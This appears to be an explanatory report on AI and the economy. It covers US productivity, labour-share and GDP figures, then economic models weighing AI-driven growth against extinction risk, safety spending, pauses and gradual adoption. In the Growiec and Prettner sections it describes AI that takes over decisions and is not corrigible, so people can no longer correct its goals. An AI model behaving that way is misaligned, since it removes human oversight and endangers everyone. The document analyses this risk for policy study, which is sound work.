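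The Bureau warns that productivity reflects the "joint effects of many influences", including investment, management, and the skill and effort of workers. For example, firms have been buying a lot of equipment, which can raise output per hour on its own. Total factor productivity accounts for that, but not for the other influences. AI may have contributed to the growth. According to Mint's *Behind job weakness are hints of a productivity revival*, Goldman Sachs found that the pickup was concentrated in technology and related sectors, such as engineering and consulting, which have some of the strongest uses for AI. But Goldman thought it premature in 2025 to credit AI with all of the acceleration.

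Some rough arithmetic shows why even a useful technology can be hard to detect. Suppose firms with a quarter of all workers use AI, on a fifth of their tasks, and that it raises output per hour on those tasks by 25%. Output per hour in the whole economy then rises by about

0.25 × 0.20 × 25% = 1.25%.

Over three years, that is about 0.4 percentage points a year, while annual productivity growth has recently changed by more than a point from one year to the next. Revisions are large too. The Bureau raised its estimate of growth in the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%, a change ten times the yearly gain in Acemoglu's estimate.

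The benefits may also arrive late. Mint notes that electricity and computers took decades to transform business. A company that buys an AI tool may have to retrain people, reorganise its records and change who approves what before its output rises. In the meantime it bears the costs, which can lower its measured productivity. Mint also cites a 2025 report from an MIT initiative that found 95% of 52 organisations surveyed had earned no return on their AI projects. The sample is small and the projects were young, so the finding describes early adoption better than it describes the technology's value.

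### The record-low labour share

In the third quarter of 2026 the labour share was 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Real hourly pay had risen by 1.0% over the year, less than half as fast as output per hour. AI moving income from workers to owners of capital could explain this, but so could workers losing bargaining power for other reasons. The share was already low before AI and has been falling for decades, and GDN Online names weaker unions and globalisation among the causes.

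The record low is also imprecise, because the figures are revised. Before the annual revision of the accounts, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) had put the second-quarter share at 52.8%, which must have been revised upwards if 53.0% is now the lowest on record. Economists could better judge whether AI is affecting the share by checking whether the share falls faster in industries that use AI heavily, and whether it keeps falling through several revisions.

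### AI investment and imported chips

AI has a more visible effect on spending. US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from the 3.4% estimated in October, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The official productivity figure of 3.6% uses the October data, so it may well rise in the revision due on December 8. The October estimate also showed business investment growing at an annual rate of 12.7% and investment in information-processing equipment at 37.4%, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026).

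Goldman Sachs estimates that AI investment will equal 1.8% of US GDP in 2026, 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028, according to the Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026). In earlier build-outs of technologies with many uses, investment peaked at 2% to 5% of GDP. These sums show that companies expect AI to be valuable, but they are not evidence that it already is, because building a data centre adds to GDP even if the centre later stands idle.

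Much of this investment does not add to US output, because the equipment comes from abroad. GDP measures production within a country, so statisticians add up spending and subtract imports. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, $70 million of it on imported chips and $30 million on American builders and engineers. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $70 million, so GDP rises by only $30 million.

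The actual figures for the third quarter follow the same pattern. Investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). That comparison leaves out data centre and power station construction, much of which is domestic. Growth also depended on factors unrelated to data centres. Using the October estimate, Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) attributes most of the improvement in growth over the previous quarter to goods that firms had produced but not yet sold.

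The Russian newspaper Kommersant drew a stronger conclusion, that AI investment is holding back US growth. In its article *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), analysts estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off growth in the third quarter. That figure counts only the imports. The same equipment is also counted as investment, so buying an imported chip leaves GDP roughly unchanged. The quarter may also have been unusual, because companies were rushing to buy some goods for data centres' power supply before new tariffs took effect in December.

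AI investment could slow the rest of the economy by competing with it for workers and materials. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* describes shortages of construction workers and a fall in investment in buildings other than data centres since the start of 2025. Prices of computers and related equipment, which had been falling for decades, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter. High interest rates and the deportation of workers have also hurt construction, so AI is probably not the only cause.

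### What GDP leaves out

GDP can miss benefits that people get for free, as Coyle and Poquiz argue. If someone uses a free chatbot to write a letter that a lawyer would have charged $200 to write, they are better off, but GDP may fall by $200. Official figures could therefore understate AI's benefits to consumers even if they measured every sale perfectly.

GDP also does not show who gains. Suppose that in a group of ten people, one gains $10,000 and the other nine lose $1,000 each. Total income rises by $1,000. If the winner consumes five times as much as each of the others and the risk-aversion coefficient is 1, a dollar lost by one of the nine matters five times as much as a dollar gained by the winner. The $9,000 in losses then matters as much as $45,000 would to the winner, who gained only $10,000. A milder version of this may be happening in the United States. Total wages rose by only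 about 0.6% after inflation in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and The National Memo argues that the strong growth in consumption came mainly from richer households spending their stock-market gains. Shares in AI companies may account for much of those gains, but the national accounts do not show which households did the spending.

GDP also leaves out the risk of catastrophe, because it measures only what a country produces in a given year. Government spending on defences against AI-enabled attacks adds to GDP, although it may only restore safety that people had before. In a hypothetical country with a GDP of $90,000 per person, suppose AI adds 2% to output but exposes everyone to a 1-in-1,000 chance of death. The national accounts would include the extra output, worth $1,800 per person, but not the added risk, which amounts to a loss of $10,000 per person at $10 million per statistical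 life.

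## Models that weigh growth against extinction

Economists weigh extra output against the risk of extinction by measuring both in terms of wellbeing. In a welfare model, people get some wellbeing from each year they are alive, and more if they consume more, so faster growth raises total wellbeing and extinction ends it. Charles Jones built the best-known model of this kind, published in an economics journal as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024). The November 2023 working paper contains a simple version of the model and a richer one.

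### How long to run a dangerous AI

In the simple version, society decides how many years, T, to run an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g and has a yearly chance δ (delta) of killing everyone. It then switches the AI off for good. Growth stops, and the survivors keep their higher consumption for ever. Jones simplifies further by letting all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. Consumption per person rises from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), and expected wellbeing is proportional to

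e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

Here u(c) is the wellbeing a person gets from a year of life at consumption c. Being dead counts as zero.

To find the best T, consider running the AI for one more year. With probability δ everyone loses u(c), so the expected cost is δ × u(c). The benefit is the extra consumption, g × c, multiplied by u′(c), the wellbeing that one extra dollar brings. Cost and benefit fall on the same number of people over the same future, so population and the discount rate cancel out. Society should continue while the benefit is larger and stop when the two are equal:

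δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c).

Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) gives the rule for when to stop:

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)).

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the United States, Jones starts with a $10 million value of a statistical life. Spread over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live, that is $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and they would give up more dollars for another year of life. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, society should run the AI until v reaches 10.

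How much richer people must become before v reaches 10 depends on the risk-aversion coefficient, γ. Jones uses economists' standard formula, *constant relative risk aversion*, in which people are equally willing to gamble a given percentage of their consumption however rich they are:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c if γ is 1.

Jones sets the constant ū, which makes being alive better than being dead, so that v equals 6 today. Let c be measured in multiples of today's average consumption, so that c is now 1. With log utility (γ = 1), v(c) = 6 + log c, which reaches 10 when log c = 4, or when consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the chance of extinction over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. With γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is only 1.57.

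| γ | Best length of use if δ = 1% | Consumption afterwards | Chance of extinction | Best length of use if δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% | None |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% | None |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% | None |

At a yearly risk of 2%, g/δ is 5. The value of a year of life is already above 5, so society should never switch the AI on. The same is true for any yearly risk above 10%/6, or about 1.7%, whatever the value of γ. Jones considers both 1% and 2% plausible, so the real risk could be above or below that threshold.

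### Why infinite consumption adds so little

With γ = 2, a year of life brings wellbeing of 7 − 1/c. That is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles and 6.9 if it rises tenfold. Wellbeing can never exceed 7, so growth in consumption can raise it by at most a sixth from today's level, while extinction would remove all of it. Economists call such utility *bounded*. Log utility has no ceiling, because each doubling of consumption adds about 0.7 however rich people already are. All values of γ above 1 give bounded utility, and Jones prefers them, as does a large economic literature.

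The ceiling may reflect what money can buy today. Houlden (2024) credits this point to the economist Philip Trammell in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an extension of Jones's model written for the effective altruism community. Someone with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago could not have bought modern medicine, so new products may raise the ceiling. If AI invented such products much sooner than people would have, it would be worth more than the model allows. But if people would eventually have invented them without AI, extinction would also destroy more value.

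### A single decision with a single risk

In the second version, society either adopts AI permanently or never does. Adoption brings a one-time chance of immediate extinction, and if humanity survives, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. The *existential risk cutoff* is the highest such chance at which adoption is still optimal in the model.

For γ = 2, the arithmetic is short. Jones assumes that 1% of people die each year and discounts the future by a further 1% a year, after allowing for births. Together these reduce the weight of each successive year by 2%. If everyone had the maximum wellbeing of 7 from the start, the future would be worth 7/0.02 = 350. People start below the ceiling, and the shortfall shrinks as consumption grows:

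- without AI, the future is worth 350 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325;
- with AI, if humanity survives, it is worth 350 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7.

AI is worth adopting only if the chance of survival multiplied by 341.7 is more than 325. Survival must therefore be at least 95.1% likely, so the cutoff is 4.9%. The working paper gives these cutoffs:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
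|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Jones also considers a *singularity*, in which growth becomes so fast that consumption is infinite. When γ = 2, this raises the cutoff only from 4.9% to 7.1%, because wellbeing is already near its ceiling and ordinary growth would deliver part of the remaining gain anyway. When γ is 1 or less, society should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and considers it a reason to prefer a higher γ.

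The exact cutoffs vary between versions of the model. In the October 2025 slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), the cutoff is 2% or less when γ is 2 or 3 and AI brings only growth. In both versions, the cutoff falls steeply as γ rises above 1.

The cutoffs are lower when there is a better safe alternative to the dangerous AI. Suppose a more limited AI, with no risk of extinction, could raise growth from 2% to 4%. The safe future would then be worth 350 − 1/(0.02 + 0.04) = 333.3, and the cutoff for the dangerous AI would fall from 4.9% to 2.4%.

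### Why longer lives change the answer

If AI could speed up growth to 10%, it might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones considers the case in which it halves mortality, from 1% a year to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The weight of each successive year then falls by 1.5% instead of 2%, and a future with AI is worth

7/0.015 − 1/(0.015 + 0.10) = 458.

Since 325 is 71% of 458, the cutoff rises from 4.9% to 29%. Most of the increase comes from lower mortality. If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2%, the cutoff would still rise to about 26%.

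Longer lives count for so much because the ceiling on wellbeing doesn't limit their value. Extra consumption can raise the value of a year of life from 6 to at most 7, but an extra year adds the full 6 or 7. Jones describes mortality and extinction as "in the same units" because both determine whether someone is alive. A person who may die of cancer has reason to accept some danger from an AI that could cure it, provided their total chance of dying falls by enough.

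A lower discount rate can lower or raise the cutoff. Jones reduces the rate so that, after allowing for mortality of 1%, each successive year loses only 0.55% of its weight. For infinite consumption with γ = 2, the cutoff drops from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the distant future that extinction would destroy now counts for more. If the rate falls to zero, so does the cutoff. But if AI also halves mortality, Jones's lower rate raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%. Each successive year in the future with AI then loses only 0.05% of its weight, one-eleventh as much as without AI, so that future counts for about eleven times as much. Longtermism can therefore support either extreme caution or accepting a very high risk of extinction, depending on how AI affects lifespans.

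### Whose lives the 29% includes

The mortality result depends on Jones's assumption that the birth rate stays fixed. When deaths halve, the population then grows half a percentage point faster every year, permanently. The model adds up the wellbeing of everyone alive at each date, so the extra people count in AI's favour. If people who live longer instead have fewer children, so that births fall by as much as deaths, the population is the same size at every date as it would be without AI, and the cutoff returns to 4.9%.

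Jones discusses this concern and offers another example, in which the same number of people are born each year and live for a fixed number of years. If nobody discounts the future, doubling the length of life justifies a risk of up to 50%. That is much less than 91%, and it still depends on twice as many people being alive at any time. Houlden describes a later version of the model that separates the rate at which people discount their own lives from the rate at which society discounts future generations. If people discount their own lives at 1% and AI halves their mortality, a lifetime is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.005) = 66.7 discounted years instead of 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50. For an AI that also brings infinite consumption, the cutoff for acceptable risk is then 1 − 50/66.7, or 25%. According to the October 2025 slides, a risk of about this size stays acceptable even if the social discount rate falls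 to zero.

The same calculation, and so the same 29%, also applies to someone alive today who cares only about their own life, has a 1% chance of dying each year and discounts their own future by another 1%. The figure is reasonable for people who take the risk on their own behalf and give no weight to anyone born later. It is much harder to defend as a judgement about humanity's future, unless one thinks a larger population is itself a great benefit.

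*Total utilitarianism* is the view that the total amount of wellbeing matters, so extra happy people make the world better. It can justify enormous risks. Houlden adds population growth at a rate n to Jones's simple model and finds that the stopping rule becomes

v(c) = g/(δ − n).

In the original model, a yearly extinction risk of 2% ruled out AI altogether. If AI also made the population grow by 1% a year, the risk would enter the rule as only 1%, and a society with log utility would again run the AI for 40 years. The actual risk would still be 2% a year, so the chance of extinction over those 40 years would be 55%. If population growth matched or exceeded the risk, a society following the rule would never stop the AI.

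This is a version of a familiar problem with maximising expected totals. A 50–50 gamble between extinction and slightly more than doubling all wellbeing has a positive expected value, and so does taking the same gamble again. After ten rounds, humanity would have less than one chance in a thousand of still existing. Most people would reject a rule that recommends this, so a high cutoff that comes mainly from population growth is a weak reason to accept a real danger.

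*Average utilitarianism* avoids this problem because only the average level of wellbeing matters, not the number of people. But if it averages over whoever is alive at each date, extending lives also adds no value when the people who would otherwise have replaced the old would have been just as well off.

### Whether extinction is worse than separate deaths

Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since either way each person has a 10% chance of dying. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that this could justify lower cutoffs.

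*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) gives one reason for the asymmetry. When some people die, others can have children and carry on, but nobody can do so after extinction. The paper compares a yearly individual death rate, m, with a yearly extinction risk, M. A purely selfish person discounts the future at roughly m + M and has no reason to distinguish the two. A family that cares equally about all its members, and whose births exactly replace its deaths, discounts only at M. If m is 1% and M is 0.1%, the selfish person discounts at about 1.1% and the family at 0.1%. Raising M to 0.2% would barely affect the selfish person's plans, but it would halve the expected length of the family's future.

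This distinction matters for the 29% cutoff, which assumes that fewer individual deaths can compensate for a higher chance of extinction. They can for a selfish person, but not for a family whose births replace its deaths, because the family would have continued anyway. Family members do value each other's lives, though, and the birth of a child doesn't cancel the loss of a parent. The family model leaves out this attachment and the selfish model leaves out the future, so an answer that takes both seriously should lie somewhere between the two models' answers.

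Growiec and Prettner also find that acknowledging a high extinction risk can discourage people from reducing it. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, humanity can expect about 1,000 more years, and cutting the risk by 0.05 percentage points adds another 1,000. At a yearly risk of 10%, humanity can expect only about ten years, and the same cut adds less than three weeks. This contrast depends on the cut being a fixed size, since halving the risk doubles humanity's expected remaining time at any starting level. A high risk therefore discourages effort only if people can't reduce it by much.

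### Why poorer people should accept more risk

Because the value of a year of life rises with consumption, Jones's model implies that poorer people should accept a higher extinction risk in exchange for growth. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, v is 2.5 for someone who consumes $20,000 a year, 6 at $40,000 and 13 at $80,000. The highest yearly extinction risk at which starting the AI would be worthwhile is 10% divided by v, which is 4%, 1.7% and 0.8% respectively.

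Their disagreement is hard to resolve, because extinction can't happen to one income group and spare another. A government that adopts AI at a yearly risk of 2% exposes the richer two groups to more risk than they would accept, while refusing it denies AI to the poorest group, which would accept that risk. With log utility the difference largely disappears, and the acceptable risks range only from 1.9% to 1.5%.

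The result also assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If the person consuming $20,000 got growth of only 2% a year from AI, their highest acceptable risk would fall from 4% to 0.8%, the same as for the person consuming $80,000 who got the full 10%.

Jones extends the argument to the poorest countries, but the formula gives absurd results there. With γ = 2, wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, which is zero at a seventh of average US consumption, or about $5,700 a year. This implies that anyone living on less would be better off dead, yet a great many people live on less and want to go on living. The model supports the claim that a moderately poor person should accept more risk than a rich one, but it can't be used to work out how much risk the world's poorest people should accept.

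People with the same income may also differ in γ. Jones speculates that entrepreneurs might not be very risk-averse, and in the simple model, raising γ from 1 to 2 lowers the chance of extinction from 33% to 4%. Growiec and Prettner (2025) suggest in *The Economics of p(doom)* that political leaders and heads of AI companies may be unusually willing to risk humanity's survival, or may feel forced to by competition. Their tolerance for risk would then determine how much risk everyone else faces.

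### How firm the numbers are

Houlden tests the simple model by letting ordinary growth of 2% continue when the AI is off. If AI brings 10% growth and a yearly risk of 1%, the best length of use for a society with almost log utility falls from 37 years to 15. In another case, the change rules out using AI at all. The original model exaggerates how much risk society should take because it makes AI the only source of growth. The effect is modest when AI would bring much faster growth, such as 30% a year.

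Growiec and Prettner reach far more cautious conclusions with a model much like Jones's second one. Their baseline has γ = 1.5, a discount rate of 3%, and growth of 1.75% without transformative AI and 30% with it. In this baseline, the highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction is 0.28%, compared with 45% when γ = 1.

Growiec and Prettner's 0.28% cutoff is low largely because their model places an extremely high value on life. They set wellbeing to zero at a minimum subsistence level of consumption. Their published cutoffs match a calculation in which today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum, which implies that someone could survive on about a dollar a year. At γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. Lowering the value to 6 while keeping their growth rates, discount rate and γ raises the cutoff from 0.28%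 to about 16%.

This doesn't mean that 16% is the right answer. The figure of 6 comes from the value of a statistical life, which reflects small individual risks. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than the same number of separate deaths has reason to use a much higher figure. But that view is a moral judgement that needs its own defence, since it doesn't follow from setting γ at 1.5.

The model's treatment of timing is more useful than its exact cutoffs. Jones assumes that any extinction happens at once, while Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that serves people well at first and becomes dangerous later. This could happen if the AI is not *corrigible*, meaning that people can no longer correct its goals when they find a problem. In the baseline, society should accept up to a 1.2% chance of extinction 50 years later, on top of a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction. If extinction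 were certain, AI would be worth having only if extinction came at least 196 years after AI took control. With the value of a year of life set at 6, this minimum falls to about 63 years.

Growiec and Prettner also consider an extinction risk that rises as the economy grows, for example because an AI ignores the side effects of its own expansion. Faster growth then makes people richer but also brings extinction closer. In their baseline, they find that AI is not worth adopting, almost regardless of how strong this link is. The high value they place on life contributes to that result, but the link between growth and risk still challenges Jones's approach, in which humanity takes the risk once and is safe afterwards.

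It is easy to compare these cutoffs with the wrong probability. Growiec and Prettner break down the overall chance of an AI catastrophe into four steps: transformative AI arrives, it takes over decisions from people, its goals are misaligned from the start, or they are aligned at first but the AI is not corrigible. If each has a probability of 50%, given the steps before it, the overall chance of catastrophe is

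0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 19%.

Once AI has taken over, however, the chance is 75%. This is the figure to compare with the cutoff, because the 19% also includes futures with neither the danger nor the enormous growth.

All of these models also use γ to describe both how much people dislike gambles and how willing they are to accept lower consumption now for more later. Growiec and Prettner point out that someone could be patient about money and still be very afraid of extinction, and that more general formulas would allow for this. Economists mostly estimate γ from ordinary choices about work, saving and investment, which are weak evidence about how much risk of extinction a society should accept.

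### What waiting could change

Jones's second model compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, but a government could also wait until AI is safer. Suppose that γ is 2, AI would bring 10% growth, and the risk of extinction is 4% today but would fall to 2% after five years of research. Adopting AI now is worth 328 (96% of 341.7), which is more than the 325 from never adopting it. But waiting five years, with ordinary growth in the meantime, is worth about 332. A risk below the cutoff is therefore not enough to justify adopting AI immediately.

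Houlden first considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming AI would bring 30% growth. The pause is worthwhile only if γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. Otherwise, the loss from delaying growth outweighs the benefit of the extra safety. The effect on the value of the future ranges from a loss of about 0.4% to a gain of 3.27%.

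Houlden then lets society choose the length of the pause, with the yearly risk falling by about 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In the original results, the best pause was sometimes five or even 13 years, but in many cases it was best not to pause. In August 2025, Houlden reported that the code behind these results had found local optima, choices that beat the nearest alternatives, and missed better ones further away. Code with this fault can reject a short pause because its losses exceed its gains, and miss a much longer one that would be worthwhile. With the corrected code, pausing is best in some further cases, so the original table understates the case for waiting.

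Houlden notes that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer unless people use the time to invest in safety. Jones concedes that such investment may lower the risk, and that it may be best to delay AI until the risk can fall no further. The cutoffs would then apply to the remaining risk. Other models are needed to work out how much to spend on safety and whether competing companies would wait.

The most robust result of Jones's model is that if AI's main benefit is more consumption and γ is 2 or more, even spectacular growth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Arguments for accepting a large risk depend on γ being close to 1, much longer lives or a larger population, and people who make them should say which they assume. Jones does not offer the model as an answer to whether society should shut AI down, and does not consider how anyone could do so.

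## Models of safety spending, delay and competition

Jones's growth model and its successors mostly take the risk of extinction as given, but society can try to lower it. One way is *mitigation spending*, meaning resources spent to make an AI catastrophe less likely, for example on alignment research or defences against engineered viruses. Society can also develop or adopt AI more slowly, or change the incentives of the companies that build it.

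### How much to spend

Jones's 2025 paper on mitigation spending starts with the Covid-19 pandemic. The virus had a mortality rate of around 0.3%, and the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their activity. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile. Jones treats the comparison as suggestive only, since the pandemic was short and 4% may not have been the right amount. The comparison is also limited because staying at home in 2020 lowered a person's own risk of infection but would not protect anyone from an AI catastrophe.

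At $10 million per statistical life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). How much of that society should spend depends on how much safety the money buys. In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and mitigation. At the best level of spending, the last dollar adds as much expected wellbeing through a better chance of survival as it would through consumption. This gives the rule

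s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life,

where s is the share of income that goes to mitigation. Effectiveness is an *elasticity*, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is in years of consumption: $10 million is about 180 times average US consumption in 2023, which was $56,000.

Jones considers it plausible that 1% more spending would lower the risk by at least 0.01%, for example from 1% to 0.9999%. For a 1% risk, the right-hand side is then at least

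0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP or more. The inputs look cautious, but the calculation assumes that effectiveness stays at 0.01 however little society spends. Going from $1 to $2 would then lower the risk by the same percentage as going from $1 billion to $2 billion. With first dollars as productive as that, spending nothing could never be best.

The full model drops this assumption. In its baseline, the risk of extinction at the end of ten years is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, and spending a second year's GDP would eliminate half of what was left of that part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best policy is to spend 8.3% a year. Neither figure gives any weight to future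 generations, and giving them a modest weight raises baseline spending to 29.5%.

Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones also solved the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they don't measure the probability that spending is worthwhile.

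Spending nothing is best when the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of survival. In the baseline, eliminating all of the removable risk would be worth about 0.6 years of GDP. A year's GDP removes half of it, and spending lasts ten years, so Jones approximates the return on the first dollar as

0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = $3.

If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the return falls to 30 cents. If spending a year's GDP removes only 10% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the return falls to 60 cents. The runs with zero spending are essentially those in which the risk is low and spending would be ineffective.

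The factor of ten in this calculation is a mistake in the March 2025 version of the model. Spending a given share of GDP for ten years instead of one buys more safety but costs ten times as much, and the model leaves out the extra cost. In the baseline, lowering the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life, but spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. With the full cost included, the first dollar returns 30 cents and the best level of spending in the baseline is zero. The 8.1% average is therefore too high, and more than a third of the runs should come out at zero.

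Heavy spending is then justified only if the risk is higher or the measures are more effective. If the risk is 5%, the lower of the two median estimates in the survey of AI researchers, the corrected model supports spending about 8% of GDP a year. The baseline may also understate the effect of early spending. It implies that the first $85 per person, or 0.1% of a year's GDP, would eliminate only 0.07% of the removable risk. If the best early projects do much better than that, some spending is worthwhile even when the risk is low.

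Giving more weight to future generations would also strengthen the case for safety spending, but Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the case doesn't depend on longtermism. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now. They object to a prominent longtermist argument that what matters most is the vast number of people who might live in the future. On that view, even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction could justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which they say democratic governments can't use as a basis for policy.

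In a country of 340 million people, lowering the chance that everyone dies by 0.1 percentage points prevents 340,000 expected deaths. At $10 million per death, that is worth $3.4 trillion, or about 12% of annual GDP. A programme that achieved this for a tenth of that sum would easily pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, even without counting foreigners or anyone born later. The government could add to the benefits whatever its citizens were willing to pay for the sake of future generations. The difficult part is showing that a programme would lower the risk by that much.

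### Whether delay makes people safer

Economists disagree about delay largely because they make different assumptions about what happens while society waits. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) argue for slow adoption in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old, safe technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may have a serious hidden flaw. If the flaw emerges, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, and some can't switch back. For instance, schools that rely on chatbots might be unable to give them up after discovering that they harm learning.

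Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the new technology is flawed. In the paper's numerical example, the initial probability of a flaw is 20%, and a flaw takes 20 years on average to emerge. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without trouble and about 3% after 40. The sectors that could do the least damage should therefore switch to the technology first, and the most dangerous ones last. If damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors using the technology can't switch back, full adoption should take about 40 years. This assumes output grows by 2.6% a year with the new technology and 2% with the old.

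If output would grow by 3.8% a year with the new technology, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. One reason is that a more powerful technology does more damage. At the paper's 4% discount rate, permanent damage that starts at $1 a year has a present value of about $71 if it grows by 2.6% a year and $500 if it grows by 3.8%.

The longer wait depends on growth being so close to the discount rate. At a discount rate of 5%, the same formula gives a wait of about 36 years for the slower-growing technology and 32 for the faster one. Faster growth is also a reason to adopt sooner if the damage would be smaller than the benefits. The case for gradual adoption is more robust, but it assumes that the old technology is safe and that society learns at the same rate however few sectors switch. If people discover flaws mainly by using a technology, slow adoption also slows learning. The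 model is better suited to harms that society would survive, such as disinformation, than to extinction, after which nobody could switch back.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that stopping technological progress would not make humanity safe, because people already have nuclear weapons and can engineer pathogens. If the yearly risk of extinction stayed above some fixed level, however low, humanity would eventually die out, so it can survive indefinitely only if that risk falls towards zero.

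Humanity may be in a *time of perils*, when it can destroy itself but can't yet protect itself well. If this period lasts 50 years and the yearly extinction risk is 0.5%, the chance of surviving it is e^(−50 × 0.005), or 78%. If all technology developed twice as fast, the period would last 25 years and the chance of survival would be 88%. The yearly risk might rise sooner, but the total risk would be lower.

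Growth can also lower the risk by making people richer. As in Jones's growth model, the value of life rises relative to extra consumption, so a richer society will give up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk can then rise at first and later fall, even if every new technology is dangerous in itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an *existential risk Kuznets curve*, by analogy with the idea that pollution rises and then falls as countries develop. In a newer version of the paper (2025), they conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

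This argument is about speeding up all technology, including defences, so it doesn't support speeding up AI while safety research continues at its old pace. It also works best for *state risk*, which depends on how long society spends at each stage of technology, rather than *transition risk*, which comes from each step forward. Ten experiments that each carry a 1% risk are as dangerous over five years as over ten, if running them faster doesn't make each one riskier. If doubling the pace quadrupled the yearly risk, the total risk would double, because the period of risk would be half as long.

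Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, derives a condition that helps to explain the disagreement. If AI development afterwards continues exactly as it would have without the pause, a short pause lowers the total risk when

m × A > w.

Here A is the risk still ahead, m is the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the risk of spending another month with the current technology. If waiting produces no new safety knowledge, m is zero and a pause only adds risk. This is close to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument, in which stopping technological progress also stops the development of defences. If the current technology is safe, w is zero and any useful research justifies a pause. Acemoglu and Lensman's model is similar, except that society learns whether the technology is flawed rather than how to make it safer.

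Gan applies the condition to a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI takes 18 months to advance from automating software engineering to outperforming the top human experts at almost all mental work. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe over that period, as an illustration rather than an estimate. Gan measures risk as the sum of the monthly rates, so 75% becomes 1.386. At the start, m is 0.086, so a month of waiting removes 0.119 of later risk and adds only 0.002. From about month 16, waiting adds more risk than it removes, because the AI already in use is dangerous and little of the later risk remains.

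A government might want to promise that the monthly risk will stay below a ceiling and, to keep a foreign rival from overtaking, that no stage of development will come more than a year late. The ceiling in Gan's scenario is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without safety research, the risk from the final AI system would be 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve the risk almost six times. Even with all the companies' computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the research takes about 17 months in total. The government has 30 months, the original 18 plus the extra year. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

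Gan finds a policy that keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The companies spend the first year on safety research alone, then follow the original path a year late. Computing power quadruples each year in the scenario, so following the path a year late takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the companies use the rest for safety. At 69% of the assumed productivity, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. However, customers get no service from these companies for 30 months and lose 13% of the service's value over five years.

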